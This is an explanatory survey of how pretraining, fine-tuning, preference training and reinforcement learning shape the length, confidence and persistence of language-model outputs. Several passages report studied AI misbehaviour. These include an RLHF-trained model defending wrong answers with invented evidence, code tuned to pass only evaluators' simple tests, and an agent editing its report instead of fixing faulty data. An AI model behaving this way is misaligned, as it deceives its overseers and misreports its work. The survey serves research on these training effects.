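These examples came from the same game as the test, so Gandhi and colleagues ran a second experiment on more general text. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into one set that contained the behaviours and another that showed little sign of them. They used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to rewrite each document as a question, reasoning and an answer. They then continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, each 8.3 million tokens long, before the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama reached a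 level comparable to the smaller Qwen model's when its pretraining text contained the behaviours, but otherwise improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

The two sets had the same format, rewriter and amount of text, so none of those can explain the difference. But Gandhi and colleagues told the rewriter to make sure the behaviours appeared in the enriched set, and gave no such instruction for the other. Some of the work in the enriched texts may therefore be the rewriter's addition rather than part of the original texts. The experiment is strong evidence that texts which show the work let later training build persistence, but weaker evidence that the web already contains enough of them. It also covers only one game and models of 3 billion parameters.

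### How long the examples are

Fine-tuning examples look much more like what users will ask for than pretraining texts do. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly fine-tuning examples can limit length. Bai, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models of that time for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words. When the request exceeded 10,000 words, the outputs became shorter on average because the models refused more often. Over 1% of user prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words, so users could run into this limit in practice.

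Bai and colleagues suspected that the length of the example answers used in training limited the length of a model's own answers. They tested this on GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. From 180,000 examples, they made several training sets, each excluding examples above a different length, and trained a separate model on each set.

| Longest example kept | Share of examples left | Longest output of the trained model |
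|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The sets' different sizes can't explain the result, because the longest output doubled between the last two, which differ by only about 2% of the examples. GLM-4-9B's pretraining included much longer documents, but that didn't help it write longer outputs. The small networks that Newman and colleagues tested failed similarly, stopping near the length of their longest training examples.

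This is the clearest case so far in which training makes outputs shorter than the task warrants, and it can happen without anyone preferring brevity. Long examples are expensive to write, so datasets contain few of them. Developers often save money by having an existing model write the examples, but the new model then inherits the old one's length limit.

The limit was also easy to remove. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, plan a long text paragraph by paragraph, with a word count for each, and then write the paragraphs in order. This raised its longest output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. They added 6,000 texts produced this way to the ordinary training examples, and models trained on the mixture could write more than 10,000 words in a single output. The 2,000-word ceiling was therefore specific to the models of 2024 and their training examples.

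The longer texts didn't appear to be much worse. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave its own planned texts an average of 91.6 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for its usual answers. The planned texts scored 5% higher for breadth and depth and about 2% lower for coherence and clarity. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the long texts sometimes repeated earlier paragraphs or kept stopping to summarise, so some of the extra length didn't reflect extra work.

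### Cutting off an agent's examples

Removing long examples from the training data affects a model differently than cutting them short. Suppose 50 examples end at 400 words and another 50 end at 1,500. If a developer removes every example over 1,000 words, all the remaining examples end at 400, and the model learns to stop there every time. If the developer instead cuts the long examples at 1,000 words without adding an end-of-text token, half the examples still continue past 400 words, and the model learns to continue past 400 words about half the time. No example then extends beyond 1,000 words, so the model's behavior past that length depends on how it generalizes from shorter text.

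In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) made the second kind of cut in the training examples for an agent that works in a terminal, a text window where it types commands and reads the results. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate 59,407 completed trajectories from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, using only the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of each trajectory. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic terminal tasks.

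| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times in eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes after an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Successes without an error | 17 | 25 | 29 | 27 |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Longer examples helped up to 12K. Extending them to 16K took 43% more training time and added no successes overall. Results on individual tasks changed more than the total did, with 11 tasks gaining 18 successes between them and 13 others losing 19.

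Dang and colleagues interpret this as a change in persistence, from quitting too early at 4K, through useful recovery from errors at 12K, to needless continuation at 16K. Some tasks fit this interpretation well. One asks the agent to modernise an old Fortran program whose build always fails at first, so every success requires a recovery. The agent succeeded in two of eight attempts at 4K, three at both 8K and 12K, and seven at 16K. The 4K and 8K versions never solved a password-cracking task, but the 12K version solved it four times and the 16K version five, in runs that averaged about 27 and 33 rounds of commands respectively. On a web-scraping task, the 4K version saw the bug and dismissed it as acceptable, or edited the final report instead of the faulty data behind it.

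The main evidence for needless continuation is that successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds at 12K and 12.7 at 16K. On the website task, the 16K version often had a working script but broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem. On a task that used the text editor Vim, the 8K version succeeded five times and averaged 13.0 rounds per run, while the 16K version succeeded three times and averaged 23.1.

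The results do not fit this account neatly. The 4K version had the longest runs on the Vim task, at 28.3 rounds, which does not look like quitting early. The 12K version, which this account considers the best balanced, did worse than the 16K version on both tasks that Dang and colleagues use to illustrate needless continuation. It succeeded once on the Vim task and three times on the website task, while the 16K version succeeded three and five times. Although successes after an error rose from 61 to 83, their share of all successes fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. By that measure, longer examples made the agent better at the tasks in general, not at recovery in particular. A manual analysis of 36 tasks, which defined recovery more strictly, instead found a small increase, from 39% to 44%.

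To explain why the gains level off, Dang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much worse the trained agent imitates complete trajectories than the best possible imitator would. If training covers the first *H* decisions of each of *N* trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ this excess loss is no more than

*B*(*H*) + √2 Γ*M* √((*C*(*H*) + log(2/δ)) / *N*).

The first term, *B*(*H*), is the bias from never seeing the later decisions. It is the largest excess loss an agent could have over a complete trajectory even if it had learned the first *H* decisions as well as possible. Dang and colleagues assume it never rises as *H* grows, and it reaches zero when the examples are complete. The second term is the error from having too few examples. *C*(*H*) measures how many different ways of behaving the agent must distinguish, which can only increase as the situations become more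 varied. *M* is the largest possible loss on a single decision, and Γ measures how much small errors in the early part can grow by the end. Lengthening the examples lowers the first term and raises the second, so an intermediate length can be best.

The formula is only a partial explanation. It bounds the error in imitating the teacher but doesn't directly predict how many tasks the agent completes. Dang and colleagues also state that it doesn't explain needless continuation, which they treat as an empirical finding.

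It did suggest a better way to train. Starting from the 8K version, the researchers ranked the later parts of the long trajectories by the probability that version assigned them, then trained further on only the most probable. With the top 75% and a length of 16K, the agent succeeded 126 times instead of 110. But training in two stages without this ranking gave 123 successes on all the long trajectories and 122 on a random 75%, so most of the improvement came from the two stages. The two-stage versions also went through the early parts of the long trajectories more often, which may account for some of the improvement. Training on the least probable 75% gave fewer successes, 114, but solved 30 different tasks at least once, against 26 for the most probable 75%.

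The levelling off after 12K also appeared on two other sets of terminal tasks, where successes went from 65 to 64 and from 139 to 137 between 12K and 16K. The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of the trained agents, not from repeated training, so some of the smaller differences between versions could be chance. All the versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and imitated the same teacher. 12K may not be the optimum in general, because the formula's second term shrinks as *N* grows, and an agent trained on many more trajectories might keep improving at 16K and beyond.

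## Preference training and the reward for looking thorough

Fine-tuning gives a model example answers to copy. In preference training, people or other models judge the model's answers, so the length of its answers comes to depend on what the judges rate highly. Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal blamed padding on graders who favour long answers. Research since 2023 largely supports his explanation, but some newer reward models are biased against long answers.

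### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees a prompt *x* and two answers, and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score *R*(*x*, *y*) that predicts such choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = exp *R*(*x*, *y*₁) / (exp *R*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *R*(*x*, *y*₂)).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

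Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's outputs score well without letting the model drift too far from where it started. The quantity to maximise is the average of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

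π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β).

No term in these formulas refers to length, so it can only enter through the choices.

### How a slight preference for length grows

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how much a reward for looking thorough can matter. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. The Stack dataset ranks answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums by their upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them after being told, for example, to be unhelpful.

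| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Pairs the reward model predicted correctly | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often, yet the reward model's scores tracked length closely. This is possible because the reward model learned little else that helped it predict people's choices. It picked the preferred answer in about 61.5% of pairs, compared with about 55.7% for always picking the longer one. A reward model that had learned only to favour longer answers would track length almost perfectly, however weak the raters' preference for length was.

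Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward model's confidence in each training pair. It stayed near zero for most pairs. The model became confident mainly on pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter.

Optimisation then magnifies the preference. Suppose the reward model has learned exactly the raters' 55.7% preference for the longer of two answers. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer's score is higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by

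(0.557/0.443)^(1/β).

Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.04, which makes the exponent 25 and the multiplier about 300. Actual training stops well short of the optimum but moves in the same direction. Tripling β would reduce the multiplier to about 7. In the WebGPT setting, tripling it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but it made little difference in the other two settings.

The same arithmetic magnifies every feature that raters like, including correctness, and it magnifies strong preferences far more than weak ones. Length has two advantages over correctness. The reward model can detect it in every pair of responses, and a language model can always write more but can't always get the answer right.

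To find out how much of the benefit came from length, Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and trained on a score that depended only on the number of tokens,

1 − |length/*L* − 1|,

with a target length *L* for each setting. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, preferred the results to the original model's answers 56%, 59% and 64% of the time for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. Ordinary preference training scored 58%, 58% and 63%. On this measure, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of judgements was worth about as much as a token counter.

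The simulated raters' preference for length may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. Sampling eight answers from the original WebGPT model and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Training on length must therefore have changed what the model wrote. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL term was responsible, because it penalizes repetitive filler more than fuller description as a way to lengthen an answer. When they removed the term in the RLCD setting, answers grew from 98 to 163 tokens and the win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

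Better data can remove the incentive to write longer answers. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before preference training, and the simulated raters preferred it to the ordinary preference-trained model 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

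### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula for the best solution to express the reward in terms of the language model itself:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore train π directly on the raters' choices by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

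Since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, this implicit reward is also a sum over tokens:

β Σ log(π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)/π₀(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)).

Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.01. A 300-token answer then gains three times as much reward as a 100-token one. If the longer answer was preferred, the model can satisfy the training objective by making many ordinary tokens slightly more likely, without learning which few tokens made the answer better.

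The sum doesn't favour long answers by itself, because DPO lowers the probability of a long rejected answer just as efficiently as it raises that of a long preferred one. But where raters prefer longer answers more often, these effects don't cancel, and at the optimum DPO multiplies the odds of the longer answer by the same factor as before. In practice, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) found that answers from three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open family of models, were 39% to 45% longer after DPO than before.

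### Whether the longer answers are better

Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter outputs that their quality doesn't justify. A correlation between length and approval doesn't establish this bias, since people may prefer longer answers because they are more useful.

Hu and colleagues split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. They then had GPT-4 answer the same prompts under different instructions, and another copy of GPT-4 judged those answers against GPT-4's ordinary ones.

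Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and it lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost more often than they won, while answers with more relevant detail won. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects approval mainly through information. Their definition of information mass already ties it to length, which makes that conclusion somewhat easy to reach. The pasted answers were also so obviously defective that they are weak evidence about subtler padding.

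Their human ratings are more informative. When GPT-4 was told to be concise, people preferred its answer to the ordinary one only 10.8% of the time, and when it was told to be detailed, they preferred it 61.6% of the time. When Hu and colleagues replaced the ordinary answers with ones written to about the same length as the concise or detailed answers, the figures moved to 29.6% and 56.0%, each about half as far from an even split. About half of the apparent preference for detail therefore disappeared. The lengths were matched only in bands of 200 words, and a finer match might have removed more.

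More of the benefit of DPO remains when the comparison answers are matched for length. DPO raised the largest TÜLU 2 model's win rate by 8.3 points against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 363 words, and by 7.0 points against answers of matched length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Length therefore does not account for most of the improvement in win rate, although GPT-4 was again the judge.

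A more common correction, the length-controlled win rate, estimates statistically what the result would be if the two answers were equally long. It differs from human ratings at matched lengths by 2 to 10 points. Hu and colleagues, who propose length matching as a rival method, criticise it for differing from human ratings by 7 to 24 points, but those ratings are of answers with unequal lengths, and a method that removes the effect of length should differ from them.

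So the objection is about half right. People do want more information than a terse answer gives, but raters, reward models and AI judges also favor answers that are longer than that information requires. When one of Hu and colleagues' prompts asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 as judge chose an answer of several hundred words, while human raters chose the shorter one. All ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest.

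### Reward models that mark long answers down

Developers responded by curating preference data to remove the advantage of verbosity. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models trained on such data and an older one, based on the DeBERTa network, that was not trained on it. For each school maths problem, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average), and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it is given.

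| Reward model | Picked the concise correct answer | Picked the verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of the same length, and it scored longer answers higher. The four newer models could, but they did worse when the correct answer was long. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one 44% of the time.

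Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, did the rewriting, so it may have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score. However, Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated verbose from concise answers. Removing it brought AllenAI-Llama-8B back up to 75.5% on the verbose answers, which is some evidence against that explanation, but it lowered the DeBERTa model to 46.6%.

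Outside school maths, the reversal is less clear. On RewardBench 2, a general test set, the scores that AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B gave still rose with answer length, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.27, though some of that may reflect better answers being longer. Among different answers to the same everyday prompt, the five reward models' correlations with length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar measure. The prompts and models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the bias towards longer answers seems to have shrunk a great deal.

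Fein and colleagues tested reward models, but not language models trained against them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, with and without a reward deduction for every token, and repeated each run with four random seeds. Under the strongest deduction, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Training without the deduction left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

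Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features that raters like for bad reasons tend to occur together, so when a developer stops rewarding one, optimisation can shift to another. The mechanism in their experiment may be simpler. Hedging takes words, so a model trained to be brief can drop "I'm not certain, but" without lowering its score, and it may also drop the facts it would have recalled on the way to the right answer.

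They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect the problem. The same corrected reward model can improve one language model and harm another, because the two models go on to produce different answers, yet its results on every such test are identical in both cases. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

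In a re-test, one published length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction.

In 2023, preference training consistently pushed models towards longer answers, but with some current reward models it could push them towards shorter ones. Companies rarely publish their reward models, so how often this happens in deployed models is unknown.

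### Confident answers and hurried raters

Raters' preference for confident answers predates attempts to correct for length. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 outputs for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. Grammar and spelling errors appeared in under 1% of outputs and had no measurable effect on the rating, so by 2023 this narrow kind of fluency no longer distinguished one answer from another.

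In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. They also believed that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, when the cautious answers contained fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may also be because good answers sound more assertive.

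Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that preference training makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which had gone through extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. But the models differed in many ways besides preference training.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for preference training with a reward model. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Its reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. After RLHF, human evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy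 hardly changed. They accepted its wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. Training with a reward model built specifically for the task had a similar effect.

The evaluators had three minutes per question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need more than ten minutes to read. They had to rely on the model's argument, and the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Paid raters often work under similar time pressure, but people with more time to check an answer may be harder to mislead.

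Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment, this time on programming, in which the model's programs became more persuasive but less readable. They had observed that evaluators try only a couple of simple tests on a program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little gain in correctness. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they had ten minutes and could run the code. The model had learned to pass the simple tests that evaluators actually relied on, which didn't require readable code.

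Newer reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, and the rate at which the five reward models preferred them to a wrong answer fell by 22.6 points on average. When both versions of an answer were wrong, the reward models usually scored the confident one higher, although a developer would want the opposite. Skywork-Llama-8B, for instance, scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7% of maths problems. Lamparth and colleagues used this reward model in their experiment, so it is unsurprising that hedging was among the things lost.

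### How much the rest of the answer counts

Preference training provides the best support so far for the claim that training rewards fluency, if fluency includes a confident tone. Until recently, it was evidence against the claim that training rewards brevity. Its effect on persistence depends on whether raters' choices reflect how well an answer ends.

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the answers in three preference datasets and trained reward models on what remained. On one dataset, a reward model that saw only the first 40% of each answer scored 76.4% on a standard test, against 75.9% for one trained on whole answers. One that saw only the first quarter scored 69.9%. With DPO, a model trained on the first halves of answers had a length-controlled win rate of 25.2%, against 24.9% with full answers and 21.5% before training. Models trained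 with DPO also differed from their starting point mostly in the first tokens of an answer.

If removing the second half of each answer from the data does little harm, training can't be teaching the model much about doing the second half well. An answer that sets out a thorough plan and carries it out begins the same way as one that leaves the plan unfinished, so a reward model trained on openings can't distinguish them.

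There are two reasons for caution. Qi and colleagues cut each answer to a fraction of its own length, so the longer of two answers stayed longer and the reward model could still use length as a cue. The total score also combines opposite changes. When the reward model was given only the first 40% of each answer, its accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on reasoning but fell from 81% to 70% on ordinary chat, so the later part does matter for some kinds of answer.

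Preference training mostly compares single answers to single prompts, so it would teach little persistence even if the raters were perfect. Raters can reward an answer that looks complete, but they seldom see a model's tenth attempt at a problem after nine failures. Training that checks whether the problem was solved can reward that tenth attempt, if the model keeps trying long enough to make it.

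## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes length

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with automatic checks of this kind. On maths problems, a rollout received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A further reward covered only the format of the output. A rollout that tried nine wrong approaches before finding the right one therefore received the same reward as one that found it immediately.

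The reward doesn't depend on length, but training can still change the length of outputs, either because longer or shorter outputs succeed more often, or because of the rule that turns rewards into changes to the model. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed to the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and the models that followed it.

### How one update works

Many published recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. The model writes a group of rollouts for each question (16 in R1's case), and the checker gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ. The rollout's advantage measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

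*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If 8 of 16 rollouts are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it has an advantage of 3.87 and the other fifteen have −0.26 each, so a rare success is weighted heavily. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, however close the attempts came.

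The update raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in a rollout with a negative one. Formally, it maximises the average over questions of

(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/|*o*ᵢ|) Σₜ min(*ρ*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ).

Here *G* is the number of rollouts in the group and |*o*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout *i*. The ratio *ρ*ᵢₜ is the probability of the rollout's *t*-th token under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than a fraction ε in one round. Some versions also subtract the KL term used in preference training.

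All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. When the tenth approach succeeds, the nine failed ones become more probable along with it.

### Dividing by length

The factor 1/|*o*ᵢ| makes training favour short right answers over long ones and punish long wrong answers more lightly than short ones. For example, a group of four rollouts might contain one right and one wrong answer of 200 tokens, and one right and one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. The advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Each token of the short right answer gets a weight of 1/200, or 0.005, and each token of the long right answer gets 0.001. For the wrong answers, the weights are −0.005 and −0.001.

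Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) correctly note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer rollout has more tokens, so a smaller weight on each need not mean a smaller total effect. The bias remains, however, because when a model learns from its own fresh samples, multiplying the slope of each rollout's log-probability by some number pushes up the average of that number. In GRPO, the number is the advantage divided by the length. The four rollouts are in effect worth 0.005, 0.001, −0.001 and −0.005, so a brief right answer is worth the most and a brief wrong answer the least.

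The effect on average length depends on the group. In the crude model with one stopping probability *h*, the push on *h* is proportional to Σ *A*ᵢ/|*o*ᵢ|. This is zero for the group above, because the right and wrong answers have the same lengths. If both right answers had 600 tokens instead, the sum would be

1/600 + 1/600 − 1/200 − 1/1,000 ≈ −0.0027,

and the update would lower *h* and lengthen the outputs. Right and wrong answers still average 600 tokens each, so without the division there would be no push at all.

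*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong rollouts roughly balance. But a real model can base its chance of stopping on what it has written so far. It can learn to stop promptly when a solution looks right and to keep writing when it looks wrong, and the rule rewards both.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a corrected rule they call Dr. GRPO. It replaces |*o*ᵢ| with a constant, such as the maximum permitted length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems under each rule. Under both, outputs got longer as reward rose. When reward growth slowed, outputs kept getting longer under GRPO,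 but Dr. GRPO limited the increase in length. On five maths tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method. PPO's formula doesn't divide the loss by response length, but all five implementations did. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every window of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. If so, the programmers introduced a preference about length unintentionally.

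### Averaging over all the tokens

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changed the same part of the rule. They had seen outputs grow in an unhealthy way under GRPO and blamed the low weight on each token of a long rollout. Long rollouts full of gibberish and repetition got too little punishment, and good long solutions taught the model too little. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

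(1/Σᵢ|*o*ᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min(*ρ*ᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)*A*ᵢ).

The two limits ε₁ and ε₂ let a token's probability rise further than it can fall. The example with four rollouts has 2,400 tokens, so each token has a weight of about 0.0004 or −0.0004, whichever rollout it belongs to. Yu and colleagues report that training became more stable and length grew more healthily, but the score on AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, rose only from 41 to 42. Skipping questions on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed raised the score from 42 to 50.

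Researchers still disagree about which average to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes length bias to token averaging and recommends averaging within each rollout first. It says that a long wrong answer "spreads its penalty thin", but this happens under the rule it recommends. It also cites Dr. GRPO in support, although Liu and colleagues designed Dr. GRPO to remove that rule.

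*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) makes a better case against token averaging. If the wrong answers in a group are three times as long as the right ones, they get three times the total weight, and punishment dominates the update. The paper also objects to averaging within rollouts, because every rollout then counts equally however long it is, and proposes a third rule. However, Dr. GRPO also gives longer answers more total weight, which follows from maximising the average reward. The imbalance may make training less stable, but it isn't a hidden bias toward some length. Removing GRPO's divisions also has a drawback, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier.

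A later variant, GSPO, adds another dependence on length. The model may have changed between writing a rollout and being updated on it. The exact correction weights each rollout by its new probability divided by its old one. GSPO takes the *T*-th root of this ratio for a rollout of *T* tokens, which keeps the weights from varying wildly. If every token becomes 1% more probable, a 100-token rollout becomes 2.7 times as probable and a 1,000-token rollout about 21,000 times, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. *ReSPO* (2026) objects that this makes the strength of the correction depend on length. GSPO also keeps the division by length, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds that this division has a stronger effect in GSPO than in GRPO.

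Token averaging is common in published work. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used it to train a range of open models, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026) use DAPO's version. These are research projects, so they are weak evidence of what companies use for the models they sell.

### Discounting and lambda

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, while PPO calculates a separate advantage for each token using a value model that predicts the final reward from the text so far. Two settings control PPO's calculation, and both can affect length.

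The discount γ shrinks a reward that arrives *n* tokens later to γⁿ of its full amount. With γ = 0.999, a reward 1,000 tokens away counts for about 37%, and one 5,000 tokens away for less than 1%. A model trained with this setting would have a direct incentive to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. If wrong answers earned a negative reward, it would also have an incentive to prolong them.

Developers mostly don't use discounting. If they did, it would be strong evidence that training favours brevity. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes γ = 1, which means no discount, as common practice in training language models. GRPO's formula has no discount.

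The other setting, λ, determines how far the estimate relies on the value model's predictions. The advantage of token *t* is

*A*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ),

where *V*(*s*ₜ) is the predicted reward given the text up to that point. Each δ is the change in the prediction caused by one more token, plus any reward received there. With γ and λ both at 1, the predictions in between cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the current prediction. With the usual λ of 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier. Unlike a discount, λ doesn't change which outputs are best, so it does little harm if the predictions are accurate.

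Yuan and colleagues found that a value model's poor predictions can make a language model stop too early. When they applied ordinary PPO to AIME problems, outputs quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the checker did not score length. They traced this to the common practice of initializing the value model from a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished answers and tend to give incomplete text a lower score, so the predicted reward tended to rise with each new token. These false gains added up to the largest advantages for the earliest tokens, which pushed the model towards short outputs. A λ below 1 made the problem worse, because almost none of the real reward reached the early tokens to correct the predictions.

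To fix this, Yuan and colleagues trained the value model before the main run and set λ to 1 for the value model while keeping it at 0.95 for the language model. The AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0. Without these changes, training had made the model stop before it had done enough work, even though the reward favored continuing.

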